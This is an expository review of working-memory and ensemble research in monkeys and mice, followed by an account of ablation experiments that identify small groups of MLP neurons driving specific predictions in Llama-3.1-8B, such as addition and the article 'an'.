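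Wang's *50 years of mnemonic persistent activity* describes how Joaquin Fuster cooled part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys in the late 1960s. While the area was cold, the monkeys did worse at a delayed response task, in which an animal sees a cue, waits, and then responds. Fuster and his student Garrett Alexander next recorded from single neurons in the area, and in 1971 they reported that many of these neurons fired faster throughout the wait.

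Patricia Goldman-Rakic and her colleagues later varied what monkeys had to remember. A cue flashed to one side while the monkey looked straight ahead, and a few seconds later the monkey had to look where the cue had been. Some neurons fired during the delay only for certain positions, so their firing carried information about what the monkey was remembering.

Wang explains this persistent firing with attractors. A memory circuit has one stable state for rest and others for the items it can remember. A brief, strong input moves it from rest into one of the others, and feedback among the neurons keeps it there after the input ends. In one test, experimenters briefly disturbed activity in a mouse's premotor cortex while the mouse was waiting to lick left or right. The activity then moved to one of two endpoints, which predicted the direction of the lick, even when the mouse chose wrongly. This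 result fits a circuit with two attractors well, although Wang notes that the activity probably encoded a planned movement rather than the memory of a stimulus.

Wang estimates that only 5 to 10 per cent of recorded neurons fire at a constant rate through the delay, fewer than the simplest version of the account suggests. The others speed up, slow down or respond only briefly. Wang argues that an attractor can include changing activity. In monkey recordings from two tasks, the remembered stimulus could be read from the same few directions of population activity throughout the delay, and most of the change over time was in other directions. Druckmann and Chklovskii's model has the same arrangement.

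### On and Off states

Much of the early evidence came from averages over many trials, which can hide gaps in firing. If a group of neurons fires for half of each delay, but at different times on different trials, the average will look continuous. Experimenters have to record many neurons at once and look at single trials to find the gaps.

In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in three monkeys. A cue appeared for 50 milliseconds at one of eight positions, and after a delay of about 1.5 seconds the monkey had to look at that position. The electrodes picked up 8,225 units over 25 sessions, an average of 329 per session. Each unit was a single neuron or a few neighbours whose signals could not be separated. A classifier used the firing at each moment of each trial to estimate whether the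 cue had been at its true position or the opposite one.

The classifier performed above chance throughout the delay when averaged over trials, but on single trials its confidence repeatedly fell to chance and recovered. Panichello and colleagues called the periods of reliable information "On" states, which lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and the lapses "Off" states, which averaged 146 milliseconds. Two distinct levels of confidence described the data better than one fluctuating level in 19 of the 25 sessions.

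Sorting noisy data into high and low periods always produces two groups, so Panichello and colleagues used half of the neurons to label the states and examined the other half. The cue's position explained 8.2 per cent of the variation in these held-out neurons' firing during On states, but only 0.7 per cent during Off states, when their firing rates also returned to their pre-cue level. The lapses were therefore shared across the local population. The state at the end of the delay also predicted how well and how fast the animal responded.

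The information came back in the same form. Classifiers trained on the response to the cue still worked late in the delay, so the direction that encoded a position had not changed. The representation kept its meaning without staying active, which Hebb's reverberating assembly does not account for. This also fits poorly with Reser's proposal, in which part of the active set always carries over to the next state.

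Something else must have preserved the position during the gaps. Panichello and colleagues looked for it in the timing of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire. They called two neurons functionally connected if they fired within 10 milliseconds of each other more often than their firing rates would predict. Only 1.36 per cent of pairs met this standard. In Off states, the sets of connected pairs for different remembered positions differed by more than chance (P < 0.001). Two neurons that had both responded to a given cue were also 2.5 times as likely as expected to be functionally connected while the monkey remembered that cue.

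These results are consistent with a memory held in temporarily strengthened connections, but they are less direct evidence than the results on firing. Neurons that receive a common input can also fire close together without being connected. Estimating a functional connection requires spikes from many trials, so the analysis shows that the pattern of pairs differed by position on average. It does not show that other neurons could have used the pattern to distinguish positions during any single gap. The differences between positions were not significant in On states (P = 0.129), which leaves open whether the connections carry the memory all the time or only when firing lapses.

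### Persistent or silent memory

The idea that memory can survive without continuous firing was already well developed when these recordings appeared. Stokes (2015) describes the mechanism in *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex*. When neurons fire in response to a cue, calcium lingers in the cells and strengthens the connections between them for a short time, roughly two seconds in the prefrontal cortex. Firing can then stop, because the strengthened connections store the memory during that time. Later input to the whole network reactivates the neurons with strengthened connections more easily than others, which makes the memory active again.

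Stokes's best evidence comes from an experiment by Watanabe and Funahashi, who gave monkeys a second task during the delay. While the animals attended to another location, the firing that encoded the remembered position almost disappeared, even on trials they got right. It returned when the second task ended. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* (2026) similarly reports that information about the previous trial's stimulus vanished from prefrontal firing and later reappeared. It also cautions that another part of the brain may have encoded the information in the meantime, which applies to both experiments.

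A silent memory should also be detectable by "pinging" the network with an input unrelated to the memory and observing the response. Stokes and colleagues found that a task-irrelevant picture shown during the delay triggered different prefrontal responses depending on what the monkey was remembering.

Wang accepts that connections can briefly hold a passive trace but doubts that they can support working memory, which also has to resist distraction and allow manipulation. Strengthened connections fade, so the most recent stimulus leaves the strongest trace, even if it is a distractor that came after the cue. Wang also cites artificial recurrent networks whose connections could strengthen and weaken. These networks could store a stimulus in their connections alone when they were trained to hold it over a short delay. They relied on sustained activity when the delay was longer or when they had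 to rotate the stimulus before comparing it with another. This is a good argument about when storage without sustained activity is enough, and the monkeys of Panichello and colleagues had an easy task with a short delay.

Stokes also argues that continuous firing takes a lot of energy, for a brain that uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. In the recordings that Wang reviews, though, the overall spread of firing rates was about the same during the delay as before it, because some neurons fired less while others fired more. This energy argument is therefore weak unless silent storage lowers total firing below its resting level.

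Mozumder, Wang and colleagues gave the most recent reply from the persistent-activity side in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025). They recorded 2,297 single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys during a similar task with a three-second delay. They proposed that individual neurons pause at different times, so that others are still firing during each pause. In one trial with 253 units, pooled firing was above its earlier level in 57 of 60 successive time bins. This held only when the cue was at the position that the recording site favoured overall. With the cue at another position, the same site showed almost no sustained increase, so an experimenter who chose that position would have concluded that persistent activity was absent.

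Mozumder and colleagues then searched for moments when all the neurons with the same preferred position fell silent. They found no more of these moments than expected by chance, and the pooled firing was more regular than in shuffled data. This is good evidence against complete silence, but in the Off states that Panichello and colleagues reported, neurons kept firing at about the resting rate, which averaged 5.8 spikes a second. Five such neurons together fire about once every 34 milliseconds, so a lapse of 146 milliseconds would leave no obvious gap in their spikes even if none of them carried any information.

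When Mozumder and colleagues used a classifier instead, they too found Off states, and an unusual balance of On and Off states accompanied errors. In seven sessions, they recorded the prefrontal and parietal cortex simultaneously. During prefrontal Off states, tuning to the remembered position became 78 per cent shallower in prefrontal neurons but only 30 per cent shallower in parietal neurons. During parietal Off states, it became 76 per cent shallower in parietal neurons and 12 per cent shallower in prefrontal neurons. So when one area's firing lost the memory, the other area's firing mostly kept it. A gap in one area is therefore weaker evidence that the brain held the memory without firing, since activity elsewhere may have preserved the position and later restored it.

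The research groups behind the two accounts both found lapses in information that neurons in one place share, and both allow that firing and short-term changes in connections work together. They disagree about which contributes more. Settling this would require recording from all the areas involved, or disrupting the connections without changing the firing.

### Ensembles with changing members

The monkey recordings follow a memory for a few seconds. A separate question is whether the same neurons take part each time a pattern of activity recurs.

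*Recurrent activity propagates through labile ensembles in macaque dorsolateral prefrontal microcircuits* (Nolan, Melugin and colleagues, 2025) studied slices of monkey prefrontal cortex kept alive in a dish, isolated from input from the rest of the brain. An electrode near the surface delivered single pulses, and a fluorescent dye showed which cells in the deeper layers responded. The study followed 2,189 cells in eight slices from eight animals over nine pulses of increasing strength. The total response grew in an orderly way with pulse strength, and the activity as a whole followed a similar path each time when plotted along its few main directions of variation.

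However, the responding cells kept changing. The weakest pulse and a medium one each recruited about a quarter of the cells, but more than half of those that responded to the medium pulse had not responded to the weakest. Three identical pulses in other slices produced a similar turnover, so the change in strength was not the reason. Across this experiment and another with trains of pulses, the Jaccard similarity between ensembles ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. Random recruitment would have given a similarity of about 0.16 if each pulse recruited 27 per cent of the cells, the average in the first experiment, and about 0.28 at the 44 per cent recruited by the trains. Some pairs of ensembles therefore overlapped hardly more than random ones would. Only four cells responded to all nine pulses, although almost none would have done so by chance.

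Papadimitriou and colleagues' assemblies also have changing members, but they draw on a limited pool. In the slices, more than 90 per cent of the cells took part at least once, so the pool included nearly every cell in view. The slices were also responding to an electric shock rather than to something a monkey perceives or remembers. The experiment shows that a population can respond repeatably through different cells, but leaves open whether an ensemble for a particular memory would change its members as much. Nolan and colleagues found that the animals' earlier scores on a test of mental flexibility were related to how strongly their slices responded overall, but not to how stable the ensembles were.

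Ensembles appear more stable in living mice. Pérez-Ortega, Alejandre-García and Yuste (2021), in *Long-term stability of cortical ensembles*, imaged the visual cortex of six mice on several days over a period of up to 46 days, while the animals watched moving stripes or a blank screen. They identified ensembles by grouping moments when nearly the same neurons were active, and counted an ensemble as stable if it kept at least half of its neurons in a later session. On the first day, 72 per cent of ensembles during the stripes and 54 per cent during the blank screen were stable. By the last session, about half were stable in both conditions. Stable ensembles kept about 68 per cent of their neurons, and new neurons replaced those that dropped out. The real recordings produced 2.8 stable ensembles per comparison, against 0.8 in shuffled data.

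The figure of 68 per cent leaves out much of the turnover, because Pérez-Ortega and colleagues analysed only neurons that were active in both compared sessions. Even when the sessions were five minutes apart, only about 40 per cent of neurons were active in both. Excluding the others was reasonable, since some may have moved slightly out of focus or given too weak a signal, but this also excluded any ensemble members that had really stopped firing. The result is best read as showing that neurons that stay active tend to keep the same partners. Fewer than 20 per cent of the neurons belonged to more than one stable ensemble.

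*Months-long tracking of neuronal ensembles spanning multiple brain areas* (2024) used implanted electrodes to follow 34 ensembles in one rat and 45 in another for over three months. Some ensembles remained detectable for longer than others.

In the mouse recordings, neurons that stayed in an ensemble had denser functional connections (0.71 of possible pairs) than neurons that left (0.35). Functional connections are correlations in activity, so this does not show that strong physical connections among the neurons kept them in the ensemble, as Hebb would have explained it. *How do cortical networks generate repeating activity patterns?*, an account of research in Alain Destexhe's laboratory, draws on a dataset that combines recordings from mouse visual cortex with electron microscope images of the connections. The neurons that took part most consistently in an ensemble were no more strongly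 connected to one another than to the cells around them. They may instead lie on paths that activity often takes.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used the same dataset and found that neurons with similar visual responses were more likely to connect than neighbours with the same opportunity to connect. Both findings can be true because neurons can respond to similar images without regularly being active at the same time. Together they suggest that wiring is related to similarity of response, but that the neurons in a recurring ensemble are not necessarily closely interconnected.

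### Recalling an ensemble with light

None of these recordings shows that an ensemble has any effect. To test that, experimenters have to change its activity. They can do this with optogenetics, which gives neurons a protein that makes them fire when light hits them. A holographic microscope can aim the light at several chosen cells at once.

In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) trained thirsty mice to lick for water when they saw stripes moving in one direction (Go) and not to lick when the stripes moved at right angles to that direction (No-Go). They scored performance as the rate of correct licks minus the rate of wrong ones, so a mouse that licked at random would score about zero. In the visual cortex of trained mice, the Go stripes reliably activated an ensemble of about 14 neurons, with six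 or seven active at a time. A similar group was active when a mouse wrongly licked at the No-Go stripes.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues first disrupted the ensemble by stimulating 6 to 13 neurons outside it during the Go stripes. The average number of active Go neurons dropped from 6.3 to 1.3, and performance fell from 81.5 to 66.8 per cent. They conclude that such ensembles appear to be necessary for the behaviour, but the results support a weaker claim. The Go stripes now activated the ensemble on only about 4 per cent of occasions, down from 88 per cent, yet the mice still did the task fairly well. Other neurons, perhaps outside the microscope's field of view, must have carried enough information. The stimulation also added irrelevant activity, which could have impaired performance by itself.

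The evidence that the ensemble can drive behaviour is stronger. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the neurons whose activity best predicted that of the rest. When the stripes were so faint that the mice often missed them, stimulating as few as two of these neurons reactivated the ensemble and improved performance. The similarity between successive patterns of activity rose from 0.26 to 0.46. With no stripes on the screen, stimulating two neurons could make a mouse lick, provided that the rest of the ensemble became active. This is the same pattern completion that Hopfield's network performs, here in a living animal. But the experimenters did not control whether the ensemble was recalled on a given trial, so greater alertness at that moment might have made a mouse more likely both to complete the pattern and to lick.

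Experimenters can also create ensembles. Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, repeatedly activated a group of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. The neurons later became active together spontaneously, and did so again on consecutive days. Stimulating a single cell could reactivate the group. This is close to what Hebb predicted, since the experimenters had created the association only by making the cells fire together.

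Stimulating part of a group does not always activate the rest. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) reports that activating visual neurons with similar preferences could either favour or oppose activity of the same kind in the surrounding network, depending on how many neurons the experimenters activated. A cortical circuit therefore completes patterns only under certain conditions, and a failure to recall a group by stimulating one set of cells does not prove that the group has no function.

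### From brains to artificial networks

Recordings can show which neurons are active together and when, but not whether an ensemble drives behaviour. Stimulating the ensemble with light can show this, but only for cells the light can reach and only if the artificial activity resembles natural activity.

In an artificial network these practical limits largely disappear. A researcher can record every node and set any activation to an exact value, so there are no unrecorded neurons to preserve a memory during an apparent gap. However, pattern completion in the cortex depends on connections through which active neurons can activate the rest of their group. In a transformer, MLP neurons in the same layer do not connect to one another, so switching on two of them can affect later layers and later tokens but cannot activate the rest of their group in that layer at that token. A network with loops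 could complete a pattern as the cortex does if training gave it suitable weights.

The comparison with silent memory is also loose, because a transformer's stored keys and values do not fade within seconds, and later activity does not alter them. The Off states in monkeys and the 46-day ensembles in mice are therefore not evidence of whether a language model's representations will come and go or last. The experimental methods do transfer to language models. Researchers can compare an ensemble's recurrence with shuffled data, test a state on nodes not used to define it, and activate a few members of an ensemble to see whether the behaviour follows.

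## Ablation tests of neuron groups in language models

In a language model, a researcher can set six neurons to zero on one prompt, leave everything else unchanged, and see how the next-token predictions change. Much of this work uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 14,336 MLP neurons per layer.

Unlike the basic node, a neuron in this model computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, the gate and the up value. An activation function leaves large positive gates almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then multiplies the result by the up value to get its activation. If the gate is positive and the up value is negative, the activation is negative, and the neuron subtracts its fixed vector from the stream instead of adding it. The same neuron can therefore push a prediction in opposite directions.

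### Neurons that add numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, which might have let it find the answer by moving six places round. The MLP in layer 18 does the addition for months as well as for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

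To locate the addition, Feucht and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream that carried one part of the problem, such as the starting month. They took that part of the model's state from the prompt "six months after October", inserted it into a run on "two months after April", and checked whether the model answered December. These swaps worked more than 95 per cent of the time just before the layer-18 MLP. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked.

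Swaps between tasks showed that the intermediate result was an ordinary number. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months could make the model answer February, and copying it from a months question into an addition question could produce 14. The model often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month. States copied from months questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

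The next step was to find the neurons responsible. A neuron that computes the answer should add a vector that lies largely in the directions that carry the answer. The score for this is

ω = ‖R d‖ / ‖d‖,

where d is the neuron's vector and R picks out the part of it that lies in those directions. The score is 1 if the whole vector lies there and 0 if none of it does. A random vector in Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream would score about 0.06 against 16 directions. With a threshold of 0.4, which Feucht and colleagues chose by eye, 28 neurons qualified for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Apart from one neuron in the hours set, all of them were among the 28.

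The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, when the activations of these 28 neurons or of the other neurons in the layer were changed. For the three calendar and clock tasks, it covers questions that go forward by up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
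| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |

The other 14,308 neurons in the layer evidently contribute little to these tasks. Reversing the signs of the activations is the most informative test of the ensemble idea. The same 28 neurons are active, and just as strongly, but the model does much worse than when they are inactive. The group represents a sum through the signs and sizes of its activations, so the sum can't be read from a list of active neurons.

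As the sum increases, each neuron's activation rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10, for example, has about the same activation for 4, 14 and 24. Neurons with the same period add vectors in the same plane, and the angle of the combined vector gives the sum's position within that period. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angle should be 144 degrees in the period-5 plane, 72 degrees in the period-10 plane and 36 degrees in the period-20 plane. Only two neurons have period 2, and they distinguish odd sums from even ones. Setting only these two to zero moved probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

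The periods also explain why the four sets overlap. Addition uses some neurons that months and weekdays do not, and these all have longer periods, which small sums don't require. The months and addition sets are better described as one mechanism that some tasks use only in part, although their Jaccard similarity of 16/28, or 0.57, would by itself be consistent with two ensembles that share members.

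Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. They probably also missed some neurons with long periods, because most of the new errors involved large numbers when they kept only the 28 neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

The addition neurons account for one layer's part in a task. A circuit is a set of nodes, often spread over many layers, that accounts for the whole task. Researchers had mostly built circuits from sparse autoencoder features because they believed ordinary neurons were too numerous and too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this belief on subject-verb agreement.

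After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The measure m is the model's raw score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns to estimate which nodes influenced m most. They then kept the top nodes, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs per pattern. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

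(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) is the average score of the intact model, m(C) the score with only the circuit left, and m(∅) the score with every node set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula but replaces m(C) with the score when the circuit is gone and everything else remains. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1, the circuit alone 4.6, and the rest without the circuit 1.2. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness 0.05.

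About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values of both measures, and circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because they used the MLP's output, after the neurons' vectors have been added together. Using the activations themselves made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating influence, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations, closed the remaining gap between neurons and features. The final tests still used the original model.

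The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each token position where it matters, and the four sentence patterns are narrow. Calling a group of neurons a circuit is also a weaker claim than calling it an ensemble, because a circuit's members need only matter for the same task. They may have different functions and rarely work together in other text.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked for groups of neurons with separate functions inside one circuit. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 by hand using automatically generated descriptions, and sorted those 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then scaled each group's activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of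 other states. Scaling five of the six groups changed the top answer in the expected way, but scaling the "state" group did not.

This result shows that very small groups can carry an intermediate step in reasoning, but it comes from one question, with hand-picked neurons and a separately chosen factor for each group. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group could alone switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

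### Finding groups without choosing a task

Both studies began with a task that people had chosen, so they could find only groups that match human categories. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) first looked for groups of neurons, which they call communities, that repeatedly matter together across ten million pieces of text. Only then did they ask what the groups do. The text came mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical pages.

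They began by estimating how much each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B influenced the model's prediction at the last token of each prompt. For neuron j in layer ℓ and prompt x, the score is

a_ℓj(x) = | h_ℓj(x) · ∂ log p(ŷ | x) / ∂h_ℓj(x) |,

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the token that the model considers most likely. The derivative measures how quickly the log-probability of that token changes as the activation changes. If the activation is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the score is 0.6, which is a rough estimate of how much the log-probability would change if the neuron fell silent. As a check, Shilov and colleagues applied the score to arithmetic prompts. The top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons that Feucht's group had found by a much more expensive method.

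For each prompt they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives a list of 150. They then built a graph in which the points are neurons and a line joins two neurons that often appear on the same lists. Two neurons that are each on many lists will often coincide by chance, so the strength of the line is a z-score:

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation.

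For example, suppose each of two neurons is on the list for 1 per cent of ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would both be listed for about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they are both listed for 1,300, the z-score is about 9.5. Shilov and colleagues kept pairs that were listed together at least five times and had a z-score of at least 8.

The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in graphs, then divided the neurons into groups. It looks for the division with the highest value of

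Σ_c [ w_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2 ],

where w_c is the total strength of the lines inside group c and n_c is the number of neurons in it. Every pair inside a group costs γ, so a group gains from a pair only if its line is stronger than γ. Suppose neuron A has lines of strength 400 to both B and C, but the line between B and C has a strength of only 100. With γ at 256, a group of all three scores 900 − 768 = 132, while A and B alone score 400 − 256 = 144, so C stays out. With γ at 128, the three together score 516 and the pair 272, so C joins. No single value of γ suits every mechanism, and Shilov and colleagues therefore ran the algorithm with six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were on the list for more than a fifth of all prompts, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

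So far the groups were only candidates. To test them, the researchers used a further ten million prompts and compared the model's predictions before and after ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)).

Here p(t) is the original probability of token t, and q(t) is its probability after the ablation. Identical predictions have a divergence of 0. If the model originally gave one token a probability of 100 per cent, a divergence of 0.2 means that this probability has fallen to 82 per cent, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it has fallen to 50 per cent.

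For each prompt, group C and set of layers S, a group had to pass three tests, all with ablation at the last token:

- Necessity: D(p ‖ p without C's neurons in S) ≥ 0.7.
- Layer necessity: D(p ‖ p without any MLP neurons in S except the always-on ones) ≥ 0.7.
- Sufficiency: D(p ‖ p with only C and the always-on neurons left in S) ≤ 0.2.

The layer test is included because some layers hardly affect the prediction for some prompts. Removing every neuron in such a layer would not change the prediction, so any group of neurons in it would look sufficient.

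In this study, the group is sufficient only to replace the MLP neurons in its own layers, on a prompt where it is already active. Attention and all the layers outside S still work. The mouse experiments met a stronger condition, since using light to activate two cells could make an animal lick even with nothing on the screen.

### Six neurons for "an"

The best-studied community makes the model continue the article "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 per cent of which ended in "an". The community is therefore specific to "an", but it could still be missing from most uses of the word. To check this, Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them, and tested six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

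Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. If the model had been certain of one word, a divergence that large would mean the word's probability had dropped to 0.7 per cent. The model's first choice actually had an average probability of 0.57, which changed by 0.42 on average. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the first choice changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons did almost nothing, but this is a weak comparison because few neurons matter at any given token.

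When the researchers instead kept only the six neurons and the four always-on ones, out of 86,016 in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053 and the average probability of the first choice changed by 0.08. Keeping only the four always-on neurons gave a divergence of 3.15, which is less than removing the six alone. Perhaps the remaining neurons shift the prediction towards unsuitable words when the six are not there to correct it. The six were unnecessary on a small share of prompts, such as "to give you an", where the common expression "to give you an example" determines the next word.

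Shilov and colleagues tested how the group's six neurons work together by trying all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts that the group had passed. In every case they removed the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
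| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 restores most of the prediction by itself, yet removing it from the full group of six makes no noticeable difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which the members contribute unequally to the same outcome and several different combinations are enough to produce it. Someone who removed one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the six matters, and could make the same mistake with Freiesleben's 37 airplane units. This redundancy also resembles the spare pathways in Hebb's assembly.

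The subset tests do not show how the members are connected. They are in different layers, so an early member could help activate a later one through the residual stream, somewhat as cells in a cortical ensemble activate one another. Alternatively, each could respond to "an" independently and add a similar vector.

Other groups are much less redundant. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In one example, the text mentions a file called Delta.exe, and without the group the model continues with "location" instead of repeating the name. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six can't compensate for its loss.

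### How much the groups explain

Thousands of communities passed the tests on at least some prompts. Nine neurons in nine layers control whether "is" or "are" follows "there". Eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 do addition, close to where Feucht and colleagues found their addition neurons. In layers 18 to 21, 42 neurons help with multiplication, division and unit conversion. Two neurons in layer 29 only suppress the word "fraction", which becomes far too likely when they are removed.

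At least one community accounted for the MLP neurons of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of held-out prompts. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when one community had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. Groups of no more than 16 neurons accounted for at least one layer on 6.7 per cent of prompts. Attention and the other layers still contribute, so these results do not mean that the groups fully explain a tenth of the model's predictions.

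Shilov and colleagues tried every combination of a community's layers on each prompt, so some groups might pass by luck. To measure this, they ran a smaller version of the study on one million prompts and shuffled neurons between communities in the same layer. The shuffled groups kept their sizes and layers, and each neuron belonged to as many groups as before. These groups covered 2.91 per cent of prompts, compared with 9.94 per cent for the real ones. So the choice of members matters a great deal, but almost a third of the coverage might not depend on it.

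One result from the same comparison fits poorly with the idea that nodes form units because they are active together. When the researchers chose neurons by the size of their activations instead of their influence on the prediction, coverage was only 2.72 per cent, slightly below that of the shuffled groups. Taking each neuron's usual activation into account gave 2.53 per cent. The five largest activations in each layer are a crude measure of joint activity, and a better measure might give higher coverage. Still, in this model, the groups that reliably affected predictions came from neurons that were influential together, and strong activity was a poor guide to influence.

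Most of the groups also do fairly simple things. Shilov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, classify 5,281 groups from one clustering. Of these, 42.3 per cent handled common phrases such as "each other", and another 19.5 per cent suppressed or promoted particular tokens. Only 2.9 per cent handled grammar, but they accounted for 15.3 per cent of the prompts that the classified groups covered. Another 3.7 per cent handled retrieval and computation. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the method favours behaviour that is frequent and immediately affects the next token. It would be harder to find a group that represented dogs in general, across many kinds of sentence.

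Failing to find a group does not prove that none exists. There may have been too few relevant prompts, the influence scores may have missed the group's neurons, or the clustering may have split it up. The procedure could also find a group where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The held-out prompts and shuffled groups protect well against some of these errors, but running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of Llama would be a stricter check.

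Shilov and colleagues measured and removed activity only at the final token of each prompt, which is the study's main limitation on the question of stability. The groups do recur, since the same neurons matter in thousands of separate texts. But the study does not test whether a group stays active from one token to the next, and it misses mechanisms that use several positions, such as neurons that process the "2" in "2+5=" before others compute the sum. A community that spans twelve layers does not show persistence in Hebb's sense either, because each layer contributes different neurons.

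### Are single neurons the right units?

These groups consist of the model's own neurons, which many researchers had stopped studying. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, or responsive to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons.

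Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, a popular explanation for polysemanticity in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The two nodes that jointly encoded dog-likeness and size each responded to both properties, even though they had only two features to encode.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the early evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the circuit originally used to illustrate superposition. The essay's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and extends it to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 per cent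 of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That test is easy, since random text is rarely about the right subject. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions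 repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large group. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the error within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Some of the apparent simplicity of mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. In two such models, expert neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, although inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Tigges's group used.

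The results for the six "an" neurons and the 286,000 are compatible. The six replace the MLP neurons of six layers on one kind of prompt, while the 286,000 preserve the predictions of a different, larger model at every layer and on every kind of token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that such results depend on which prompts researchers study, which is a problem for anticipating behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Shilov's group likewise found that its communities were sensitive to the choice of text.

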